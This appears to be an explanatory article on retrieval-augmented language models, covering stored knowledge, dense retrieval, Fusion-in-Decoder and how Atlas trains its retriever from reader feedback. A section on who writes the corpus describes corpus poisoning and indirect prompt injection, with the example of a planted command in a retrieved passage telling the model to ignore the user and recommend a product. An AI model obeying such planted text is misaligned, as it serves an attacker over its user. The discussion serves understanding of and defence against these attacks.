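# Few-shot learning with retrieved documents, and how far language models trust what they retrieve

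## Few-shot learning, stored knowledge and retrieved documents

A retrieval-augmented language model receives documents fetched from an outside collection before it answers. An ordinary language model relies only on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so any fact it states must be stored there in some form. A retrieval-augmented model can also use facts from the documents. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do office assistants that answer from a company's own files.

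Retrieval lets a fairly small model answer factual questions after seeing only a few examples of the task. It also lets the operator update the system by changing the documents. However, mistakes and deliberate falsehoods in those documents can end up in the answer.

### Facts in the weights

A language model learns by predicting words in a huge body of text, and predicting them well often requires factual knowledge. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentence with the name of the British currency missing. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, fills the gap with "pound". BERT stores this fact in its weights, not as text, and it is hard to tell where in the network it is. Researchers call such knowledge parametric memory because weights are also called parameters. Answering from parametric memory alone is called closed-book answering.

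Models seem to store much of their knowledge in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's internal representation separately. Research summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes these layers as acting like a lookup table, in which a pattern in the input serves as the key and the layer's output pushes the prediction towards the associated value. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used controlled datasets of simple facts, such as the capital of the USA, and found a capacity of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. A university's founding year, for example, has roughly 500 plausible values, so storing it takes about 9 bits, or four to five parameters at the lower rate. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the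 2024 paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Language models get obscure facts wrong mostly because those facts appear too rarely in their training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted, for each test question, the training documents that mention both the question's subject and the answer. Accuracy rose with the count, and the paper presents evidence that the link is causal. Models of the time would have had to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found much the same using the popularity of a question's subject. Newer training methods have not obviously helped. Li compared 100 open-weight models with known release dates and found no detectable gain over time in how many obscure facts a model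 of a given size can produce.

However, a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when shown the original text leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and object swapped. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly, and 11 to 12% even when they could reason before answering. Models did worst on rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, storage was 5 percentage points lower for facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages than for those from the most visited, and recall of stored facts was 21 points lower.

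These results are more compatible than they first seem. A fact in Wikipedia is fairly prominent by Li's standards, since some of Li's hardest questions are about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters cannot answer those reliably. So a large current model probably stores rare facts from Wikipedia but has trouble recalling them, and it probably lacks facts that are more obscure.

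A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training ended, no matter how large the model is. Updating a fact that has since changed takes more training.

### Learning a task from a few examples

Few-shot learning means learning a task from a few examples, and it comes in two forms. In the first, the user writes the examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, and adds the new case at the end. The model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, made this form famous. The second form is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the examples that changes the weights. In *Atlas* (2022), Izacard, Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned their model this way, using just 64 questions with answers in their best-known experiment.

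Neither form supplies much knowledge. Sixty-four example questions can teach a model to reply with a short name or date, but not the answer to a sixty-fifth question. GPT-3 had to draw that answer from its 175 billion parameters, which were set during the original training. Izacard and colleagues asked whether the facts could instead be stored outside the model, with the weights encoding how to use them. The question matters most for knowledge-intensive tasks, such as open question answering and fact checking, which a person could not reasonably do without looking things up.

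### Looking the answer up

*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, collects questions that people typed into Google, such as "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode?" A closed-book model would answer this from its weights, while a retrieval-augmented model takes more steps, and most of the work happens before anyone asks the question.

The system starts with a corpus, the collection of texts it may consult. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut it into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar vectors. The stored vectors form the index. The retriever converts each question into a vector as well, scores the passages by how well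 their vectors match it, and returns the k best, known as the top-k. Lewis and colleagues set k to 5 or 10 in training.

With luck, one of these passages comes from the Wikipedia article on airplane mode, which explains that the setting stops the device from transmitting radio signals and so disables phone service. The language model itself, called the reader, receives the question and the passages and writes "no".

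The passage does not contain that "no", so the reader has to infer it. This is why the reader is a language model rather than a program that copies out phrases. It receives only the top-k passages, so a perfect explanation ranked just below the cut-off contributes nothing. The reader also still uses knowledge stored in its weights. On questions where no retrieved passage contained the right answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% right. An answer can therefore come from the passages, the weights or both, and the user usually can't tell which.

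Retrieving facts instead of storing them in the weights saves a lot of parameters. In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) compared a closed-book model of 11 billion parameters with a 770-million-parameter reader that could search Wikipedia. The closed-book model answered 36.6% of the Natural Questions test correctly, and the smaller reader answered 44.1%. They add that both systems took up roughly the same amount of memory. The facts still needed space, but the smaller system stored them as plain text, which people can read and edit.

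Retrieval can still help when a model has already trained on the text it retrieves. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) let models search their own training data, which gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of searching new text. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to large commercial models. The result fits what Calderon and colleagues found about recall: a document can help by bringing up something that the model had stored but could not access.

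### From REALM to search chatbots

REALM, from Google, trained the retriever and the language model together. Training raised a fetched document's score if the document made a missing word easier to predict, and lowered it otherwise. A few months later, Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, attached a retriever to a model that writes free text. They named the method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that is still used.

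Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) then scaled up retrieval in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. Their model, RETRO, draws on a database of 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and retrieves new text for every 64 tokens it processes. It performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, with 25 times fewer parameters. Atlas, introduced in 2022, applied retrieval to few-shot learning, which earlier work on retrieval had largely not addressed.

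Today's search chatbots keep the basic scheme but retrieve from the open web, usually through a search engine, instead of a frozen encyclopedia. The pages they find go into the prompt of a general-purpose model. A research agent repeats this process many times, using what it has read to choose the next search, and finally writes a report. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) count such agentic systems among the newer variants of RAG. They consider it an open question whether these designs leave attackers fewer openings or just different ones. The change of corpus matters at least as much as the change of design, because Wikipedia has editors who revert vandalism, whereas a search chatbot may read a page that somebody put up the same day.

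### The test sets

Research in this area relies on a few test sets. Natural Questions contains real Google queries of eight words or more. For each query, annotators marked the paragraph on a Wikipedia page that answers it, plus a short answer where there was one. The training set has 307,373 examples. Retrieval researchers mostly use an open version, which keeps only answers of up to five tokens and withholds the page, so the system has to find it. TriviaQA, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), has 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and these tend to be more convoluted.

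FEVER tests fact checking. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) produced 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators labelled each one as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. KILT, by Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), combines eleven datasets, including these three, and links them all to one copy of Wikipedia from 1 August 2019. It covers question answering, fact checking, dialogue, entity linking (deciding which Wikipedia page a name refers to) and slot filling (supplying a missing property, such as where Einstein studied).

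*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Many of the questions require calculation or judgement as well as facts, which limits how much retrieval can help.

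For FEVER and MMLU, the score is the share of correct labels or choices. Free-text answers are usually scored by exact match. As Izacard and Grave describe it, the answer is converted to lower case and stripped of articles, punctuation and extra spaces, then counted as correct if it is identical to any entry on a list of acceptable answers. If the list contains only "pound", then "The pound." is counted as correct but "Pound sterling" is not. Exact match is therefore strict, and it measures agreement with a list written at a particular time, which may differ from the truth.

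These tests also treat the corpus as correct. Petroni and colleagues dropped evaluation examples whose evidence they could not find in their copy of Wikipedia, so that the corpus would contain the evidence for every remaining question. Outside entity linking, this removed 18% of examples on average. Claims in FEVER may be false, but they are judged against Wikipedia. High scores on these tests therefore don't show how a system behaves when the corpus is wrong.

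### Who writes the corpus

Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", once with an index of the older Wikipedia and once with the newer, and kept the weights the same. With the 2016 index the model named the 2016 leader in 70% of cases, and with the 2018 index it named the 2018 leader in 68%. Accuracy was 12% or less when the answers were scored against the leaders from the other year.

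They fairly present this as an advantage, because replacing the index brings the model up to date. They also call the memory "human-writable". But the experiment equally shows a risk, because whoever writes the corpus influences the answer, and a false text can take effect without retraining the model.

Text in the corpus can be wrong for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Some of it contains honest errors, and Lewis and colleagues concede that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual. Some of it, like the 2016 article on Peru, was correct when written but is now outdated, and replacing the index with a current one fixes this. A current index doesn't protect against falsehoods that someone plants in the corpus so that the system will repeat them, which researchers call corpus poisoning. An attacker can word a planted claim so that the retriever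 ranks it highly for a chosen question.

A retrieved passage can also contain a planted command aimed at the model, such as an instruction to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain product. Tran and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and rightly treat it separately from corpus poisoning. A command is neither true nor false, so other passages can't contradict it as they could a false claim about airplane mode, and the model fails if it obeys the command at all.

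Trust in retrieved evidence is how far a model's answer follows the retrieved text when that text is wrong or contradicts the model's memory. If a model ignored retrieved passages, errors in them could not affect its answers, but it would have no information from after its training ended. If it always followed them, anyone who could edit the corpus could control its answers. Real systems fall somewhere in between. How much do current systems trust retrieved text, and what would it take to reduce this trust without losing the benefit of retrieval?

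## How passages are found, and what the search score leaves out

A false passage can mislead the reader only if the retriever selects it. The retriever selects passages using a single score for how well each one matches the question.

### From documents to the top-k

The first step is to split the documents into passages. For Atlas, Izacard and colleagues divided each Wikipedia article into its sections and cut long sections into equal pieces of fewer than 200 words, which produced passages averaging 78 words. Short passages suit the method because each passage gets only one vector, and unrelated material in a long passage makes that vector less specific.

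The neural network that turns the passages into vectors is called an encoder. Atlas started from an existing retriever called Contriever, described in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021). Contriever is built on BERT, which produces a vector for each token, and it averages these into a single vector of 768 numbers for the whole passage.

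Atlas's Wikipedia index takes up 49 GB, and its full index, which includes web pages, takes up 587 GB. For the search to be fast, the whole index has to be in the memory of graphics processors. Izacard and colleagues found they could compress the two indexes to 4 GB and 50 GB with little loss of accuracy.

The encoder also turns the question into a vector, and a passage's score is the dot product of the two:

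s(q, d) = f(q) · f(d)

Here q is the query, d is the passage and f is the encoder. The dot product is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of two vectors and adding up the results. For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. The retriever then returns the k passages with the highest scores; k was 20 in Atlas's main training.

This is dense retrieval. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, describe it as still the dominant approach, because it finds relevant passages with little computation. The encoder handles passages and questions separately, so the passage vectors can be computed in advance, and a new question takes one run of the encoder and a lot of simple arithmetic.

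Dot products have no fixed scale. To compare them, researchers often use the softmax function, which turns the scores of K passages into positive shares that add up to 1:

p(d | q) = exp(s(q, d)/θ) / [exp(s(q, d₁)/θ) + … + exp(s(q, d_K)/θ)]

A lower temperature θ gives the top passage a larger share. Suppose three passages score 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5 the first passage would get 0.87, and at 2 it would get 0.51, but the order stays the same. Atlas uses these shares to train the retriever on feedback from the reader.

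Softmax only compares the passages with each other, so a share of 0.67 does not mean that the passage has a 67% chance of being right, or even relevant. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same shares as 2, 1 and 0, so the best of three useless passages can also get 0.67.

### Matching words and matching meanings

An older method, BM25, is still widely used. It scores a passage by which of the query's words it contains and how often, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for the passage's length. BM25 needs no training, but it relies on near-exact word matches, so "phone" in a question doesn't help find a passage about "telephony", and an Arabic question will hardly ever find an English document. Dense retrieval can handle both cases.

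A dense retriever must first learn which texts belong together, and one way to train it is on questions that people have matched with suitable passages. DPR, a well-known retriever from 2020, was trained on such pairs, but it transfers poorly to new material. On BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests ranging from fact checking to citation prediction, DPR averaged 25.5 points on nDCG@10, while BM25 averaged 43.0. This measure gives credit for relevant documents among the first ten results, with more credit for higher ranks.

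Contriever learns without labelled pairs. Training takes two random stretches of text from the same document, deletes a few words from each, and treats one as a question and the other as the passage to find. Stretches from other documents serve as wrong answers. Training adjusts the encoder to increase the right stretch's share in a softmax like the one above. This works because two parts of a document usually concern the same subject. The stretches can also overlap, which teaches the encoder to give high scores to exact word matches, much as BM25 does.

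This procedure does not separate true documents from false ones, because two halves of a hoax belong together as much as two halves of an encyclopedia article do.

Trained without labelled data, Contriever found more of the relevant documents than BM25 in its first 100 results on 11 of 15 BEIR datasets. On Natural Questions, its first 100 passages contained the answer for 82.1% of questions, against 78.3% for BM25. BM25 still did better on the first ten results on BEIR, mainly because of two datasets. One is about Covid-19, and Contriever's training texts predate the pandemic. The other has long documents, on which dense retrievers perform poorly.

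BM25 and dense retrieval have different weaknesses, so some systems use both. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) merges the two rankings with a method that doesn't require their scores to be on the same scale.

### Truth, dates and authors

The search score depends only on the text of the question and the text of the passage. It does not account for whether the passage is true, who wrote it or when.

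Natural Questions includes a question about making and receiving calls in airplane mode. If a web page falsely stated, "Yes, you can make and receive calls in airplane mode", and an encyclopedia gave the correct explanation using terms such as "radio transmission" and "telephony", BM25 would very likely rank the false sentence first because it repeats nearly every word of the question. A dense retriever might well do the same.

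The encoder is a language model, or derived from one, so it may have factual knowledge that affects the score. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested this on 12 retrievers and rerankers built from larger language models. Each test item offered four nearly identical continuations of a text, only one of them true. In one item, the true continuation was that a bill may have been known as a "Telegraph Bill", and a false one had "Wireless Bill" instead. The original language models typically chose correctly 60 to 70% of the time. The retrievers made from them mostly scored 25 to 35%, and guessing would give 25%.

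The comparison is somewhat unfair to the retrievers, because Wu and colleagues scored them by similarity but scored the original models by how probable they made each sentence, which is what those models were trained to estimate. The retrievers' weights may therefore still contain the knowledge, but it hardly affects the similarity score, which determines the passages the reader gets. When Wu and colleagues added 996 unrelated sentences to the four options, the best retriever's accuracy fell only from 33.3% to 26.6%. That retriever is evidently good at finding sentences on the right subject but bad at telling which of them are true.

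Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, looked at what raises the score. Using 250 questions about facts in Wikipedia, they found that retrievers favour short passages, passages that mention the subject early or often, and passages that spell its name exactly as the question does. They then tested several of these features together. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title without naming the publisher, and the other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. The eight retrievers tested scored the document with the answer higher for 0.4% to 8% of the questions. When the researchers added a false answer to the repetitive document, it scored higher than the document with the true answer every time.

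This is close to a worst case, because few real documents include a fact about a video game in a description of a Nigerian town. When the two documents differed only in whether the opening sentence contained the answer, the better retrievers tended to score the one with the answer higher. So the presence of an answer affects the score, but less than the wording around it does, and the same wording can also raise the score of a document with a false answer.

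An honestly written passage can still be out of date, and the search score may not reflect that. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well. Lewis and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with world leaders by replacing the whole index, but a company's files are more likely to contain both versions.

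*TEMPS* (Hassani, Romero and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a question about who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017. A passage about a different director-general's term is just as close in topic. The paper adds a second score for how well the dates fit and combines it with the usual one. On a test built from passages that differ mainly in time, this put the right passage first for only 25.4% of questions, compared with 19.9% for the best earlier method for handling dates.

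Information about authors also has to come from outside the similarity score. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply the similarity score by a weight for the type of source. The system in *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) looks up each website in a separate dataset of trust ratings.

### A second look at the best candidates

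Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the retriever's best results. A common type is the cross-encoder, which processes the question and one passage together as a single text. This lets it relate individual words in the question to words in the passage, whereas Contriever compresses each passage into a vector before any question is asked. But a cross-encoder must run separately for every pair of question and passage. Atlas's Wikipedia passages alone would require 37 million runs per question, so a reranker usually processes only the first hundred or so candidates.

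In the tests of Contriever, reranking with a cross-encoder raised BM25's average score on BEIR from 43.0 to 48.6. It also raised the average of a Contriever with extra training on labelled search data from 46.6 to 50.2. But on the dataset with long documents, reranking lowered BM25's score from 36.7 to 27.1.

Rerankers judge relevance more accurately, but they still score only relevance. The rerankers that Wu and colleagues tested were also much worse than the language models they were built from at picking the true sentence. Shim and colleagues point out that reordering can also leave misleading passages in the set that goes to the reader, where they can cause a wrong answer even when the useful passages come first.

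General-purpose language models can also rerank passages when given a question and a batch of passages to put in order of relevance. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven such models, all from 2024 or earlier, by putting invented publication dates in front of passages. They gave the passage in 100th place the date 1 January 2025 and dated each passage above it one year earlier than the one below it, so the top passage was dated 1926.

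All seven models moved the supposedly newer passages up. Most shifts were small, averaging about two to five places depending on the model, but one passage moved 95 places. So a reranker of this kind can take dates into account, but it uses the date written in the text, and whoever writes the text can choose that date.

### What the corpus holds

How much the search score's omissions matter depends on what is in the corpus. Most of Atlas's corpus came from the web. Izacard and colleagues combined 37 million Wikipedia passages from December 2021 with 350 million passages from the February 2020 crawl of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered the web documents by length, average word length, proportion of letters and digits, and number of repeated tokens. Such filters remove junk but not well-written falsehoods.

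On MMLU, an exam-style test, about 85% of the passages Atlas retrieved came from the web part of its index. The other 15% came from Wikipedia, which makes up only about 10% of the index. Wikipedia's share varied a lot by subject: it was 73% for abstract algebra and 3% for questions about moral scenarios. The retriever had no rule favoring either source, so these differences presumably reflect where it found text similar to the questions.

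### Search agents

Atlas normally searched once per question, whereas current search products often send several queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, current in autumn 2026, gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After processing the results, it might follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025", which is far more specific than anything in the question. In its advice to website owners, Google uses the term "query fan-out" for a set of related queries that its model generates and sends at the same time.

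Deep-research agents break a question into parts and then search over several rounds, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) describe in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. For each result, the agent may get only the snippet that a search engine displays, or the full page.

Web search engines rank pages by more than text similarity. Google says its AI features rely on its main search ranking and quality systems, and OpenAI says ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to help users find relevant and reliable information. Neither company gives the full formula, so outsiders can't tell how much weight reliability gets. These systems probably filter out many low-quality pages that a plain dot product would let through, but OpenAI warns that results can still be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

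Different queries can return the same page, so a single page can matter more than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found this when they gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three openly available research agents. Between 17 and 23% of the addresses that the agents retrieved led to user-generated content, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, and some of these pages came up repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

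## How the reader combines passages and trains the retriever

The reader produces a single answer from the retriever's top-k passages. In Atlas, Izacard and colleagues also used the reader's predictions to estimate which passages had helped, then trained the retriever to rank such passages higher.

### Fusion-in-Decoder

Atlas's reader is built on T5, a Google language model with two parts. The encoder, which is separate from the retriever's, converts the input into one vector per token. The decoder then writes the answer token by token. Both parts use attention, which updates a token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors.

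The obvious way to give T5 twenty passages is to join them into one long input. Atlas instead uses Fusion-in-Decoder, a method that Izacard and Grave introduced with their Wikipedia-searching reader of 2020. It puts the question and the article's title in front of each passage and runs the encoder on each of these short texts separately. It then joins the resulting vectors end to end, and the decoder attends to all of them as it writes:

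answer = D([E(q, d₁); E(q, d₂); … ; E(q, d_K)])

Here E is the encoder, D is the decoder, q is the question and d₁ to d_K are the passages. The decoder can combine a name from one passage with a date from another. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that the order of the passages makes no difference, because the encoder gets no information about their positions.

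Encoding passages separately saves computation because attention compares every token in an input with every other token. Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens each. Joined together, these would make an input of up to 25,000 tokens, or 625 million pairs for each attention operation. Encoded separately, they make at most 100 × 250², or 6.25 million pairs. Doubling the number of passages doubles the number of pairs if they are encoded separately, but quadruples it if they are joined.

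The total saving is smaller than a hundredfold, because attention is only part of the encoder's work and the rest grows in proportion to the number of tokens, whether the passages are encoded separately or together. *FiDO* (de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the encoder's total computation. For a small T5 with vectors of 768 numbers, the formula implies that separate encoding cuts this total to about a sixth in this example.

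They also found that the decoder takes up most of the time needed to answer a question, even though the encoder does far more arithmetic. For every token of the answer, the decoder has to load stored data on all the passages from memory. Answering became seven times faster when only every sixth decoder layer attended to the passages and the decoder used a lighter form of attention. So the encoding scheme makes it practical to use many passages, but doesn't make the system fast by itself.

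When Izacard and Grave increased the number of passages from 10 to 100, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 points on TriviaQA. Most earlier systems, which copied a phrase out of a passage, had stopped improving at 10 to 20 passages.

The drawback is that the encoder can't relate one passage to another, so the decoder has to do all the comparing. Today's general-purpose models usually take all the documents in one long prompt, but engineers have also tried processing passages separately so they can store and reuse the results for popular ones. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) reports that this saves a lot of computation but makes the answers worse, and attributes the loss to the missing attention between passages. Fusion-in-Decoder probably suffers less, because its reader also processes passages separately during training.

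### Four ways to learn from the reader

Matching training questions with suitable passages by hand takes a lot of work, and many tasks have no such labels. A common shortcut is to treat any passage that contains the right answer as suitable. In *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) show how this goes wrong with a question about Ada Lovelace's birthplace. A sentence about her death in London in 1852 contains the right answer, London, but doesn't say where she was born. The shortcut doesn't work for fact checking, where the answer is a label such as "refuted" that rarely appears in the evidence.

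Izacard and Grave therefore used the reader to produce the labels. Izacard and colleagues compared four versions of this idea for Atlas. All four require only questions and their answers, but they differ in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Each uses the softmax shares from the previous section, written here as p_RETR(d_k).

Three of the four compute a target share for each passage and then train the retriever to match the targets. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

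KL(target ‖ p_RETR) = Σ_k target(d_k) × log[target(d_k) / p_RETR(d_k)]

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are equal and positive otherwise.

Attention distillation takes its targets from the decoder's attention. If the decoder gives the tokens of a passage a lot of weight while it writes the answer, the passage presumably mattered. Atlas multiplies each token's attention weight α_n by the length of the vector v_n that the weight applies to, because a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. The average over a passage's tokens and over all the attention operations in the decoder gives a score G_k, and a softmax turns the scores into targets:

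p_ATTN(d_k) = exp(G_k) / Σᵢ exp(Gᵢ), where G_k = average of α_n‖v_n‖

Izacard and Grave found evidence that attention indicates which passages are helpful. Their reader answered 48.2% of questions correctly when given 100 passages, 42.9% when given only the retriever's top ten, and 46.8% when given only the ten that had received the most attention.

EMDR² comes from Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*. It has no explicit targets. The reader gets one passage at a time, and p_LM(a | q, d_k) is the probability it then gives to the training answer a. Training maximises

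log Σ_k p_LM(a | q, d_k) × p_RETR(d_k)

This sum is large when the retriever gives its biggest shares to the passages that make the answer most probable.

Perplexity distillation uses the same probabilities but turns them into targets directly:

p_k = p_LM(a | q, d_k) / Σᵢ p_LM(a | q, dᵢ)

The name refers to perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

Leave-one-out perplexity distillation, or LOOP, asks how much worse the prediction becomes without a passage. The reader gets all the passages except d_k, and the lower the probability of the answer, the higher the target for d_k:

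p_LOOP(d_k) = [1 / p_LM(a | q, all passages but d_k)] / Σᵢ [1 / p_LM(a | q, all passages but dᵢ)]

LOOP runs the reader on many passages at once, as in normal use, but takes more computation. If two passages state the same fact, removing either one changes little, so LOOP gives both a low target, whereas perplexity distillation would give both a high one.

In all four versions, these losses train only the retriever. The reader has its own loss, which falls as the training answer becomes more probable given all the passages.

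### A worked example

Suppose the training question is whether you can make and receive calls in airplane mode, and the training answer is "no". The retriever returns three passages with scores of 2, 1 and 0, which at a temperature of 1 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first is a forum post that repeats the question without answering it, the second is an encyclopedia's explanation of airplane mode, and the third is an airline's safety notice.

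The reader now predicts the answer from each passage alone. Say that it gives "no" a probability of 0.05 with the forum post, 0.30 with the encyclopedia and 0.15 with the safety notice. These add up to 0.50, so the targets for perplexity distillation are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With unrounded shares, the divergence is

0.1 × log(0.1/0.665) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.245) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.090) ≈ −0.19 + 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.71

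Training pushes each score in proportion to the target minus the current share. This difference is −0.57 for the forum post, +0.36 for the encyclopedia and +0.21 for the safety notice. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the new shares would be 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, and the divergence would fall to 0.31. A few more steps would put the encyclopedia first. In practice, training changes the scores by changing the retriever's weights, so the scores for similar questions and passages change too.

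In the same case, EMDR²'s pushes are −0.39, +0.37 and +0.02, so it barely raises the safety notice's share. If training continued on this one example, EMDR² would eventually give the encyclopedia the entire share, while perplexity distillation would stop at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Perplexity distillation therefore leaves some share for second-best passages, which seems sensible for a reader that can use twenty passages at once.

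### Useful passages and true passages

A passage gets a high target if it makes the training answer more probable, whether or not the passage is true. If the answer is true, passages that state the truth will usually get high targets, but the retriever can learn about truth only as far as the labels are true. If someone had labelled the airplane question "yes", the same calculation would favour a web page claiming that calls work in airplane mode.

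Even true labels don't guarantee that the passage is good evidence. The sentence about Ada Lovelace's death may well make "London" more probable, and it would then get some credit even though it answers a different question. A capable reader should give it less credit than the shortcut does, but probably still some.

Annotators get most answers right, so useful passages and true passages mostly coincide during training. But a new question comes without a label, and the retriever has only the texts of the question and the passage. It can therefore favour true passages only if it has learned to recognise them from their text, and Wu and colleagues' tests of retrievers, described above, suggest that similarity scores are a poor way to do this.

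Usefulness also depends on the reader. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) identified the passages that most helped each of several language models, then gave them to the other models. Each model did best with its own passages, less well with passages chosen by people, and worst with passages chosen for a different model. A passage's truth does not depend on which model reads it, so usefulness measured this way must also reflect something else, such as what each model already knows.

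Current research has largely adopted usefulness as the goal of retrieval. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that retrieval for language models should aim to improve answers rather than match the topic, and they list answer probabilities and attention among the ways to measure usefulness. They define usefulness by the quality of the answer, such as its correctness, so they also assume that someone knows the correct answer.

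### Joint pre-training on masked text

Sixty-four questions are far too few to train a reader and a retriever to work together, so Izacard and colleagues first trained both on ordinary text. They hid about 15% of each chunk of text, in pieces averaging three tokens. The retriever searched the corpus using the remaining text, and the reader had to fill in the gaps. The hidden words serve as the answer, so perplexity distillation works just as it does for a question.

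An example from Guu and colleagues, who had used a similar task for REALM, shows why retrieval helps with this task. The model has to fill in the word "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, which doesn't retrieve documents, gave "Fermat" a probability of about 1 in 90 trillion. REALM retrieved a document saying that 257 is a Fermat prime and that a polygon with 257 sides can therefore be constructed. Given this document, REALM's probability for "Fermat" was close to 1. Its average probability over the top eight documents was 0.129.

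REALM scored 38.2% on Natural Questions when trained to fill in hidden names and dates, which often require outside knowledge, and 32.3% when trained to fill in random hidden tokens. Izacard and colleagues hid random pieces of text and also tried two other tasks: continuing a text from its first half, and writing a Wikipedia section from its title. Averaged over three test sets with 64 examples each, filling in the hidden pieces scored 42.4, writing sections 40.8 and continuing text 40.1.

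Atlas draws its training text from the collection it searches, so the best match for a chunk with gaps is the same passage without them. Izacard and colleagues removed this passage from the results. Otherwise, the reader could have copied the missing words without learning to draw on related texts. Guu and colleagues note that the retriever would also have learned to look for exact matches. Any copies of the passage elsewhere in the collection would remain, though, and web pages are often copied.

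Masked text makes the problem with labels worse because the "right answer" is whatever words were on the original page, and most of Atlas's pages came from the web. If the hidden words are part of a false claim, the loss rewards the retriever for finding another page that repeats the claim.

### Keeping the index up to date

Each training update to the retriever makes the stored passage vectors slightly out of date. Guu and colleagues therefore recomputed REALM's index of these vectors about every 500 training steps. When they refreshed it 30 times less often, accuracy on Natural Questions dropped from 38.2% to 28.7%.

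Izacard and colleagues estimate the extra cost, relative to training with a fixed retriever, as

overhead = (N × P_RETR) / (4 × B × K × P_LM × R)

The numerator is the compute needed to encode all N passages with a retriever of P_RETR parameters. The denominator is the compute needed for the R training steps between refreshes, each with B examples and K passages per example, for a reader of P_LM parameters. The factor of 4 accounts for the extra compute that training takes compared with running the model. The reader in these tests had 3 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the retriever. With 37 million passages, 64 examples per step, 20 passages per example and a refresh every 1,000 steps, the overhead is 37 million divided by 128 million, or roughly 30%.

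That is tolerable in pre-training, but fine-tuning on 64 questions took only 50 steps of 32 examples each. By the same formula, refreshing the Wikipedia index once would take almost 12 times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

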